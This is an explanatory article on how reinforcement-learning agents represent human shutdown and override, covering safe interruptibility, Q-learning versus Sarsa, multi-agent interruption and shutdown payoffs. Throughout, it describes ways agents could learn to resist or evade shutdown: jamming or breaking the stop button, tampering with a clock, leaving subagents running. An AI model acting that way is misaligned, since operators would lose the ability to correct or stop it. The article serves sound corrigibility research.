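# How reinforcement learning represents human shutdown and override: terminal states and forced actions

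## Background: what a learning agent records when a human steps in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated maze or a factory floor. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time.

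People who supervise such an agent sometimes have to intervene. An intervention is any human act that stops the agent or changes what it does. A shutdown is an intervention that ends the agent's run, as when someone presses the stop button on a robot rolling towards a ledge. An override replaces the action the agent chose with another, called the forced action, and the run continues. For example, a safety driver takes the wheel when a self-driving car in training drifts off the road.

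If the agent is still learning when a human intervenes, it also learns from the intervention. It may learn that interventions reduce its reward, which gives it a reason to avoid them, for example by disabling the stop button. Or it may learn to rely on them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the example of a supervisor who keeps a car on the road during training but will be absent once the car is in use. A car that has learned to rely on the supervisor could then drive off the road.

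### The warehouse robot

The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). A robot can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the designers set the reward for carrying at 1 and the reward for sorting at 0.6. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors, and the robot receives a reward of 0.

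On average, then, a trip that should have been worth 1 is worth 0.5, which is less than 0.6, and the robot comes to prefer indoor work. (The numbers are only a sketch. They set a whole trip against one spell of sorting and ignore the walk out, which the paper counts as a separate step with reward 0.)

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers wrote the reward function correctly, so their problem differs from the more familiar one of an agent that exploits a badly written reward. They argue that the problem arises because the robot treats the person's interventions as part of the task, like the weather, when it should treat them as external to the task.

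If people will carry the robot inside every time it rains, its outdoor trips do yield less reward, and a robot that learns to stay inside has learned something true. This counts as a mistake only because the designers want the robot to value outdoor work as it would if nobody ever had to interrupt it. Much of the disagreement over how to represent interventions is about whether designers should always want that.

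### The task as a Markov decision process

To see where the intervention enters the learning, one needs the standard model of the task, the Markov decision process or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in (for the robot, inside and outside);
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
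- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. So if a supervisor tends to intervene because of something the agent did an hour ago, the present state has to include some record of it.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum

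```
r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …
```

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2. In general a constant reward of 1 has a return of 1/(1 − γ).

Some tasks go on indefinitely, while others are split into separate runs called episodes. Each episode ends in a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward beyond any fixed reward for entering.

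Many learning methods work with action values. The action value Q(s, a) under a given policy is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The optimal action values, written Q*, assume the best possible policy from then on, and they satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

```
Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value, over next states s′, of max_x Q*(s′, x))
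```

Here max_x means the largest value over all actions x available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent that knew Q* could behave optimally by picking the action with the highest Q* value in each state.

### Two ways to update an estimate

The agent starts with arbitrary estimates of Q* and corrects them as it goes. It can wait until a run is over, add up the rewards that followed each action, and move the estimates towards those totals. Or it can correct an estimate after a single step, using the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. This second method is called bootstrapping, and it works even in tasks that never end, where there is no final total to wait for.

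Two classic bootstrapping rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, recur throughout the literature on interventions. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r, landed in s′, and there took action a′. The rules are:

```
Q-learning:  Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_x Q(s′, x) ]
Sarsa:       Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]
```

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. The bracket is the target the estimate moves towards, and the rules differ only in its last term. Q-learning fills in the value of the best action available in s′, whether or not the agent took it. Sarsa fills in the value of a′, the action that actually came next. (The name strings together the five things the rule needs: state, action, reward, state, action.)

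Q-learning and Sarsa compute different targets whenever the agent's next action is not the one it currently values most. Suppose a step gives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.5, and the agent values the two actions available in the next state at 2 and 1. If it then takes the action valued at 1, the Q-learning target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the Sarsa target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Learning agents regularly and deliberately take actions that look worse. An agent that always picked the action with the highest estimated value might never discover that another was better, so a common method, ε-greedy, chooses at random with a small probability ε and takes the best-looking action the rest of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the agent will behave optimally from the next step on, with no more random moves, while Sarsa assumes the agent will keep behaving as it does now,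 random moves included. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Sarsa as an on-policy method, which learns the value of the policy that generates the behaviour, and Q-learning as an off-policy method, which learns the value of the best policy regardless of the one the agent follows.

In a standard exercise, an agent has to cross a grid along the edge of a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. One move in ten is random. Q-learning settles on the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, so a random move occasionally takes the agent over. Sarsa settles on a longer path further from the edge, because its estimates for the cells near the edge include the falls. An override is like one of these random moves in that the action occurs even though the agent did not estimate it to be the best.

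Without human intervention, Q-learning and Sarsa both converge to the optimal policy under the usual conditions, which Orseau and Armstrong set out. The MDP must be finite, with bounded rewards and every state reachable from every other. Learning rates must shrink over time, but not so fast that learning stalls. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, while its share of random moves falls to zero. So if what the two rules learn differs in the long run when a human keeps intervening, under conditions otherwise like these, the interventions are responsible.

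### One event, three log entries

Both rules learn from a log of steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. A human intervention has to go into that log in some form, and the physical event does not dictate which. Take the robot outside in the rain. Its policy has chosen to carry a box. A person switches it off and takes it indoors. Three different entries are all defensible descriptions of what happened:

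| What the designer logs | State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | outside | carry box | 0 | terminal state |
| The run continues, with the executed action | outside | stop | 0 | inside |
| The run continues, with the proposed action | outside | carry box | 0 | inside |

When an intervention is logged as an ending, the agent can't bootstrap from the value of a next state, so the target is the reward alone, plus any payoff the designer has attached to the terminal state. This is the natural choice for a real shutdown. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown similarly, as a set of states the agent cannot leave. A designer can also log an override as an ending. Gunter and colleagues point out that, for an agent whose training is over, one may treat an override as the end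 of one run, let the human choose the next action, and then start a new run.

Logging the executed action keeps the run going and records that the robot stopped. The robot then updates its estimate for stopping outside in the rain, but not its estimate for carrying a box, because the log does not show it trying to carry one. Orseau and Armstrong favour this treatment. They temporarily replace the robot's behaviour rather than altering what it observes, so the record looks as if the robot itself had decided to follow a different policy for a while. The update for the earlier decision to go outside depends on the algorithm, because Q-learning and Sarsa use different values for what came next.

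Logging the proposed action also keeps the run going, but it records the action the policy chose instead of the one the human forced. The log then contains a step in which the robot tried to carry a box and ended up indoors with no reward. The learning rule treats the override as part of the environment's transition probabilities, like a slippery floor, so carrying boxes appears to succeed on some days and fail on others. This is what happens in the original warehouse example, and it produces the average of 0.5.

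Langlois and Everitt note that this last option works only if the override depends solely on the current state and what the policy would do in that state. A supervisor might instead test the agent in a simulator and override it in the real world because of what it did in the test. Transition probabilities can't express that because they depend only on the current state and action, and the same action in the same state would be allowed for one policy and blocked for another. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action MDP adds to the ordinary model a rule that turns the policy's choice into the action executed.

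Discarding every run that contains an intervention avoids the choice but can introduce a bias of its own. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows this in a small MDP, and Orseau and Armstrong repeat the warning. The bias arises because whether a run is kept can depend on how it was going. Suppose the robot can take either of two ramps, one of them icy, and a person grabs it whenever it starts to slide. Deleting the runs with a grab leaves only crossings in which the robot didn't slide, so the icy ramp looks as safe as the dry one.

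### A two-state problem

The warehouse example allows only a rough calculation. For exact numbers, Orseau and Armstrong use a smaller MDP with two states, s1 and s2, two actions, a and b, and a discount of 0.5. The agent starts in s1, where action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in s1, and action a gives a reward of 1 and takes it to s2. In s2, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. A supervisor overrides the agent only in s2, by forcing it to take action b. We assume that both actions in s2 lead back to s1, but the values below would be the same if either of them left the agent in s2.

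| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal value without interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | 1 | s2 | 2 |
| s1 | b | 0.9 | s1 | 1.9 |
| s2 | a | 1 | s1 | 2 |
| s2 | b (the forced action) | 0 | s1 | 1 |

The values follow from the Bellman equation. An agent that always takes a earns 1 at every step, so its return from either state is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Taking b once in s1 and then following the best policy gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, and taking b forever gives 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If nobody intervenes, the agent should choose a in s1 and pass through s2, which is better by 0.1.

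### Corrigibility, and three positions

Work on these small problems serves a broader aim, corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to accept or assist human correction, including shutdown, without manipulating the people who correct it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the problem as creating an advanced agent that lets its makers correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. He treats interruptibility, the requirement that an agent not learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones, as one subproblem. This requirement is much narrower than corrigibility, because a robot could meet it and still do nothing to help its operators notice that something was wrong. Gunter and colleagues (2024) regarded corrigibility as a whole as unsolved.

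Researchers have taken three main positions on how training should represent an intervention. Some treat it as a forced action that the learner should ignore. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes the goal as an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted again, a property Orseau and Armstrong call safe interruptibility. Others focus instead on shutdown and represent it as a terminal state, with the values or the training arranged so that the agent gains nothing by hastening or delaying it. A third group holds that an intervention is evidence about what people want, and that an agent that ignores it discards the most useful information its supervisor can offer.

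## Overrides as forced actions the learner should ignore

The argument for ignoring interventions during learning is that they aren't meant to change the task or reward the designers specified. The person who shuts down the warehouse robot may do so for reasons unrelated to how well it works, such as rain, a visitor in the yard, or a software update. If the robot learns from these interventions, each one shifts its task slightly away from the one the designers specified, and she has to consider what she is teaching it each time she intervenes. Ignoring them during learning lets her step in whenever she needs to while the robot still learns the original task.

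This matters most when training and use differ. Engineers testing a planetary rover on Earth will carry it back whenever it leaves the test area, but nobody will do that on another planet. Orseau and Armstrong also mention that an operator might take over a robot to get it out of a delicate situation, or borrow it for a job it never learned and earns no reward for. They also want the learner not to seek interruptions, which it might do if it happened to earn high rewards while borrowed.

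MIRI contrasts safe interruptibility with utility indifference, an earlier proposal for systems that don't care whether their programmers change their goals. In safe interruptibility, the goal stays the same, and the programmers intervene only on the agent's behaviour.

### The interruption operator

Orseau and Armstrong describe this temporary change of the agent's policy with three components:

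- The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether to interrupt now. It might return 1 when a sensor finds the robot at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control.
- The interruption policy π_INT is what the agent does during the interruption, such as stopping all motion or backing away from the edge.
- The bound θ, also between 0 and 1, caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. It can change over time.

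Together they turn the agent's policy π into an interruptible policy, INT(π):

```
INT(π) = θ · I · π_INT + (1 − θ · I) · π
```

Suppose the robot's own policy, π, is to carry a box, and the interruption policy is to stop. If someone has pressed the button (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the robot stops with probability 0.9 and carries the box with probability 0.1. When I = 0, it follows π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy, which is what the agent would do if left alone, and INT(π) the empirical policy, which is what it actually does.

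θ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. Both I and θ are part of the agent's control software, and they don't change the environment's transition probabilities. Each logged step is therefore still a true sample of what happens after the executed action, which is why the interruptions don't alter the task.

### Acting as if the interruptions were over

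Orseau and Armstrong define success with a test that doesn't penalise the agent for the reward it loses while people interrupt it. They imagine that someone permanently removes the button at time t, after a history full of interruptions. They then compare the return of the best possible policy from that point with the return of the agent's own policy π. If the gap shrinks to zero as training goes on, the interruptions have done no lasting harm to what the agent learned.

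In symbols, let h_t be the history up to time t that the agent produces while following INT(π). Let V(π, h_t) be the expected discounted return from following π after that history with no further interruptions, and let π* be the optimal policy for the uninterrupted task. The policy π is asymptotically safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is some sequence of bounds θ_t rising to 1 for which

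```
V(π*, h_t) − V(π, h_t) → 0   as t → ∞, with probability 1
```

That is the strong version. The weak version only requires the average gap over the first t steps to go to zero as t grows, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

This definition is demanding because "for every" covers any pattern of interruptions and any forced behaviour, even if it is foolish or hostile. But the definition doesn't limit how long the learner takes to recover from the interruptions.

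Designers who can finish training before anyone needs to interrupt the agent can avoid this problem by applying the operator only to the finished policy. The definition is for agents that are still learning when people interrupt them.

### The two-state problem with overrides

In the two-state problem, if nobody intervenes, going through s2 (action a in s1, worth 2) is slightly better than staying in s1 (action b, worth 1.9). In s2, the supervisor can force action b, which gives a reward of 0 instead of 1.

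Now let the supervisor's override take effect on half the visits to s2, so θ = 0.5. Write V1 and V2 for the returns from s1 and s2 of an agent that always chooses a:

```
V1 = 1 + 0.5 × V2
V2 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × V1
```

The solution is V1 ≈ 1.67 and V2 ≈ 1.33. Orseau and Armstrong give only an upper bound of 1.75 for V1, which leaves out every override after the first visit to s2. Always choosing b is worth more, 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so an agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive should stay in s1, where nobody overrides it. In general, always choosing a is worth 2 − 2θ/3, so b is the better choice once θ exceeds 0.3.

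An agent that stays in s1 is not safely interruptible, because if the overrides stopped, it would keep earning a return of 1.8 indefinitely when 2 was available. So the policy that earns the most under interruptions is, in general, not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. A designer who wants safe interruptibility has to give up some reward during training.

Q-learning makes that trade without modification. When the supervisor forces b in s2, the log records s2, b, a reward of 0 and a return to s1. The rule moves its estimate for b in s2 towards 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct, and doesn't change its estimate for a in s2. To value a in s1, it uses the estimate for the best action in s2, whether or not the agent was allowed to take that action, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The estimates in s1 remain 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so the agent keeps going to s2.

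Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense for any finite MDP that meets the usual convergence conditions, provided the agent explores enough despite the overrides. Langlois and Everitt extend the result to overrides that depend on the whole policy, such as when a supervisor tries to interpret a neural network's activations and lets it proceed only if satisfied. They argue that designers can deliberately choose an algorithm whose built-in assumptions keep the agent from taking its overseers into account.

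### Why Sarsa fails, and how to fix it

Sarsa updates an action's value using the value of the next action taken, even if that action was forced. Suppose it starts with the correct uninterrupted values, and the supervisor forces b on half of its visits to s2. The target for a in s1 is then 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on those visits and 2 on the others. The average, 1.75, is already below the 1.9 that Sarsa assigns to b in s1, so the agent switches to b there. With θ held at 0.5 and exploration fading, its estimates for s1 settle at 1.7 for a and 1.8 for b.

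Sarsa hasn't miscalculated anything here, because the policy it evaluates includes the overrides.

The repair, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, changes one term in the update:

```
Sarsa:       target = r + γ Q(s′, a′),  where a′ is the action executed in s′
Safe Sarsa:  target = r + γ Q(s′, a′),  where a′ is drawn from π in s′
```

The supervisor still forces b in s2, and the robot still carries it out. But to update its estimate for the previous step, the learner draws an action from its own policy, as if it were about to act freely. Unless it explores at random, it draws a, so the target is 2 again. Safe Sarsa converges to the same values as Sarsa would without interruptions, and it is also safely interruptible in the strong sense. It requires one extra draw from the policy per step.

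### Why the stop button must sometimes fail

Both guarantees depend on the agent trying every action in every state repeatedly, which overrides can prevent. Suppose θ is 1 from the start, so the supervisor always succeeds in forcing b in s2, and all estimates begin at 0. The agent never takes a in s2, so its estimate for that action stays at 0. The estimate for b settles at 0.9, making it the highest in s2. In s1, the estimate for a is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, compared with 1.8 for b, so Q-learning avoids s2, as Sarsa does.

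So θ has to stay below 1 during training. It also has to rise towards 1, because an agent that goes on ignoring a fixed share of button presses isn't under control. The agent's own random moves, which it makes with probability ε, have to fade as well, or it will never settle on the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that balance these demands, where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1:

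| Schedule | Random moves | Bound on interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| By n, the number of visits to the state | ε = c/√n | θ = 1 − c′/√n |
| By t, the number of steps so far | ε = c/log t | θ = 1 − c′/log t |

The first schedule works as follows. With m actions available, the chance that the agent escapes interruption on its nth visit, makes a random move and happens to pick a particular action is at least

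```
(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(m n)
```

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent takes every action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, the chances would shrink like 1/n², their sum would be finite, and the agent might stop trying some action.

The second schedule is slow. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, about one press in fourteen still fails after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes failures rare from the start, but the learner then gathers experience more slowly in the states where people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

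This requirement is awkward for an emergency stop, because a robot at the edge of a cliff should not ignore the button to improve its value estimates. The problem is smaller if the supervisor intervenes on only some visits to a state, since the learner can get the missing experience on the others. If she always intervenes there, the designers have to choose between a stop that never fails and a learner that learns the value of the blocked actions.

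### An ideal agent

Finite MDPs are a narrow setting, and the worry about shutdown mostly concerns far more capable agents. Orseau and Armstrong offer a counterexample to some writers' claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being switched off because that lowers its expected reward. Their idealised agent learns to act well in any environment that a deterministic computer program could generate. No real computer could run this agent, so the result shows only what is possible in principle.

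Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known idealised agent, assigns a prior probability to every computable environment and updates on experience, but a bad prior can keep it from ever becoming optimal. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start from a design by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. That agent goes through a fixed list of possible environments, picks the first one consistent with its history, and follows the optimal policy for it. It occasionally acts at random, for longer stretches as time goes on, which gives it a chance to discover that its current model is wrong.

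Orseau and Armstrong make two changes. They start the random stretches more often, with a probability that shrinks like 1/√t instead of 1/t, which lets the agent become obedient sooner. Under the original exploration rate, θ would have to follow 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 after a million steps. With more exploration, it can follow 1 − 1/log t, which is about 0.93 at the same point. They also stop the agent from switching models between one random stretch and the next, which only simplifies the proof.

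The proof that interruptions do no lasting harm is roughly as follows. Suppose the agent has settled on a wrong model that makes it lose reward. Some finite sequence of actions would then produce a result that contradicts the model. The agent keeps returning to stretches of random actions, which eventually become longer than that sequence, and each stretch has some chance of passing without an interruption. The agent therefore eventually performs the whole sequence and discards the model. Its average loss tends to zero, so it is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

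An agent can thus plan well over long horizons and still have no reason to stop people from overriding it. When it plans, it always assumes that it will carry out its own future actions, so it never plans to prevent an override.

### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in a shared environment, overriding one of them also affects what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a small penalty for following too closely.

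Adam often takes over his car and brakes, while Bob never intervenes in his. But Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Because braking slows both cars, Bob's car earns the most reward by tailgating. Adam's brake still works, but he can no longer use it safely, even if he needs to slow down for snow. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent wouldn't be enough, because Bob's car, which nobody overrides, learns from the overrides of Adam's.

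The earlier definition doesn't carry over either. What is optimal for one agent depends on what the others do, and a group of learners may never settle down at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the comparison with an optimal policy. A group of agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if two conditions hold for any initiation function and interruption policy:

- for some sequence of bounds θ rising to 1, the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often;
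- given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities for the next estimates do not depend on θ.

In symbols, the second condition is

```
P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s_t, a_t)
```

What an agent learns from taking a given action in a given state must not depend on whether anyone in the group can be interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule neutral if its formula doesn't include the interruption probability θ and the data it learns from don't depend on θ once the state, everyone's actions and the current estimates are known. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral. Ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next executed action, which an interruption can change.

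Whether a neutral rule is enough depends on what the agents can observe. A joint action learner sees what every agent did and keeps a separate value estimate for each combination of actions. Bob's car would have one estimate for following closely while Adam's car brakes and another for following closely while Adam's car drives on. If Adam brakes more often, Bob's car gets more data about the first combination, but the value of each combination stays the same. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration meet the definition.

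However, Bob's car still has to guess what Adam's will do before it can choose an action. If it guesses from past behaviour, the interruptions still influence it. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the definition would have to cover such guesses too. Joint tables also grow quickly. With ten agents and five actions each, every state has almost ten million combinations of actions.

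Designers therefore often use independent learners, each of which records only its own action, but a neutral rule isn't enough for these learners. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1. It then plays 0 only if it isn't interrupted and a random move lands on 0, which has probability (1 − θ) × ε/2. With ε = 0.2, the first agent's choice of 0 earns the reward 10% of the time without interruptions, but only 1% of the time when θ = 0.9. The first agent can't see why, so it lowers its estimate of 0's value.

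The remedy is to signal to every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then delete the interrupted steps before learning. Whether a step is deleted depends on the state and the actions but not on the step's outcome, so the remaining steps show the same mix of outcomes as an uninterrupted system would. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with this filter meet the definition. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where deleting whole episodes does cause bias, because whether an episode is deleted depends on where a chance transition took the agent. The deletions remove unlucky outcomes and double the estimated value of an action from γ/3 to 2γ/3, which is higher than the γ/2 that a better action is worth.

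They regard the signal as realistic because it could arrive the same way as the reward. That is plausible for one company's warehouse robots, but less so for cars from different manufacturers on a public road. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for a single agent, because it covers each step of learning but not the behaviour the agents eventually learn. If a group could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, overrides may still push it towards one of them by making some situations more common.

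### What the agent won't prepare for

Orseau and Armstrong concede that their approach may not suit every algorithm, and they single out policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of action values. Policy search includes evolution strategies and the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train neural networks. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa work because they can fill in the value of an action the agent didn't take. An evolution strategy scores a whole policy by the reward it collected, so it has no action value to correct.

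Orseau and Armstrong also set aside scheduled interruptions. Suppose the operators switch a robot off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They don't want it to resist, but they do want it to finish what it is doing and put down anything fragile by 1:59. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may need a completely different solution. One option is to treat a predictable pause as part of the environment, so that the robot learns to plan around it, but this also gives it a reason to tamper with the clock if it can.

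The nightly pause is a mild case of a general problem. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, use the label "ignorance" for designs in which the agent behaves as if some event were certain not to happen, and they count Q-learning among them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour effective disbelief and compare it to the betting of an agent that is sure a coin will never land heads, and so will bet against heads at any odds.

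The two-state problem shows how much reward an agent can lose this way. Suppose the forced action in s2 gives a reward of −100 instead of 0. Q-learning still values a at 2 and b at 1.9, so the agent still enters s2. With θ = 0.5, its actual return from s1 is about −31.7, compared with 1.8 if it had stayed put. A sensible supervisor wouldn't force such a harmful action, but an agent of this kind offers no protection against one who does. Langlois and Everitt point out that such an agent also fails to avoid damaging itself when the damage works by changing which actions it executes.

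Even a well-chosen override can cause problems after the agent regains control. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that had to reach its destination through moving traffic with incomplete sensor data. Its policy was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. When a supervisor temporarily took over the steering, the memory kept updating on manoeuvres the policy hadn't chosen. Information about the task became harder to recover from the memory, and the risk of collision rose once the agent was back in control. The study also tested three redesigned networks that received information about the interruption. The best of them had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network and did no worse on uninterrupted flights.

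The drone result is about the agent's memory rather than its motives, and it doesn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong. Their definition depends on how well an agent would do from the situations that interruptions leave it in, so a drone that keeps flying badly after it regains control doesn't meet it. The drone result does show that "ignoring" an override should mean keeping it out of the agent's estimates of what actions are worth, though the agent may still need to know that an override is happening.

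A more serious objection is that an agent indifferent to interruptions has no reason to protect its off switch, even though it has no reason to disable it. If the stop button sticks out and catches on the shelves, a robot that learns to work faster without it may break it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a similar weakness in a simple scheme that compensates an agent for the reward it loses by shutting down. The agent lets people shut it down when avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but the scheme doesn't reliably remove the incentive to bypass the button or to turn into an agent without one. It also doesn't make the agent build the same shutdown properties into subagents, other programs it creates to help with its work. Everitt and colleagues warn that subagents may keep running after someone shuts down the original.

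Yudkowsky adds that interruptibility changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. It does nothing about an agent that foresees that people might switch it off and that this would stop it from reaching its goals. If such an agent knew about the code that makes it interruptible, it would have no reason to keep that code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise argues that building in a function that suspends the agent when someone presses a button doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that understands the consequences will by default resist being switched off.

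The usual reply is that protecting the switch is the designers' job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges, so that the agent can't tamper with them. On this view, the learning rule keeps the agent from acquiring a motive to attack the switch, and engineering guards against accidents and indifference. This division looks sound for a warehouse robot trained by Q-learning.

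The reply is weaker for an agent that foresees interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent plans ahead and still doesn't interfere with the switch, so foresight alone isn't enough to cause resistance. But their framework separates the agent from its environment. The override acts on the agent's choice of action, and the agent's models cover only what happens after that choice. Everitt and colleagues note that this separation is unrealistic for a robot that is part of the world it acts in. A robot whose model of the world includes its own controller can predict that a press of the button will stop its arm, and can plan around the button as it would any other obstacle.

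## Shutdown as a terminal state with a chosen value

An agent that predicts its own shutdown has an incentive to plan around it only if the shutdown changes its return. Designers who represent shutdown as a terminal state adjust that change by choosing the state's value.

One argument for this view is that a switched-off robot stops earning rewards, so a learner has to include the ending in its estimates to predict correctly. If it ignores the ending, it may start jobs it won't be able to finish. The value assigned to shutdown is also part of the return, so it affects every algorithm that maximises return, including evolution strategies, which can't use a repair like Safe Sarsa's.

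### The two-state problem with an ending

In the two-state problem without interventions, going through s2 (action a in s1) is worth 2 and staying in s1 (action b) is worth 1.9. Now suppose that each time the agent arrives in s2, a supervisor ends the run with probability 0.5. If the run ends, the agent receives a payoff c instead of everything it would have earned from s2 onwards.

Write V1 for the value of s1 under the best policy and W for the value of going on from s2 when the run doesn't end:

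```
W        = 1 + 0.5 × V1
Q(s1, a) = 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × c + 0.5 × W)
Q(s1, b) = 0.9 + 0.5 × V1
```

V1 is the larger of the last two values. Four choices of c give:

| Payoff c | Value of a in s1 | Value of b in s1 | Value of going on from s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.475 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.14 |

When c = 0, the agent stays in s1. Even Q-learning learns to do this, although overrides in the same place didn't affect it, because the shutdown is now part of the environment. After a shutdown there is no next state to take a value from, so the target for a in s1 is 1 + 0.5c, which equals 1 when c = 0. Safe Sarsa has the same problem because it has no next state in which to choose an action.

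The result still depends on how the shutdown is logged. If the log records the agent arriving in s2 and then a forced action called "stop", Q-learning can again value s2 by the best action there. The shutdown then has no effect on the agent's choice in s1 as long as c is below 2.

At c = 1.3 the two actions in s1 tie, and above that the agent goes through s2 as the designers want. But at c = 1.3 it still has an incentive to avoid shutdown. Continuing from s2 is worth 1.9 and the ending is worth 1.3, so an agent that could jam the button just before the supervisor pressed it would give up as much as 0.6 to do so. The two values are equal only at c = 2. An agent able to influence the shutdown would prevent it if c were lower and seek it if c were higher.

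The value of c that produces the tie in s1 also depends on how often the supervisor steps in. If she ends the run with probability p on each visit, the tie occurs at c = 1.9 − 0.3/p, which is 1.6 when every visit ends the run and −1.1 when one visit in ten does. The balancing value of c is 2 for every p. Designers therefore can't tell from the agent's route alone whether they have chosen c correctly.

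### Where the rewards have their zero

In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because all returns shift by the same amount. If the task can end, the same addition can change them. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the two-state problem, while leaving c at 0, lowers each value by 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 when there is no shutdown. In s1, a and b are then worth −2 and −2.1, so a is still better by 0.1.

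With a 0.5 chance of shutdown in s2, a is worth −1.43 and b −1.81. Shutdown is now attractive because it stops further losses. The agent would go to s2 even if the reward for a in s1 were as low as 0.33 on the original scale, where the reward for b is 0.9. Without shutdown, it would go only if the reward for a were at least 0.85.

Subtracting 2 from the rewards has the same effect as raising c to 4. Subtracting 1 is equivalent to setting c to 2 and makes the agent indifferent. So designers who leave the payoff at 0 still choose how attractive shutdown is when they decide which outcomes count as positive.

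Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence in AIXI. Some of the programs AIXI considers as models of its environment stop producing observations, so the probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a terminal state with a reward of 0, although no designer chose that value.

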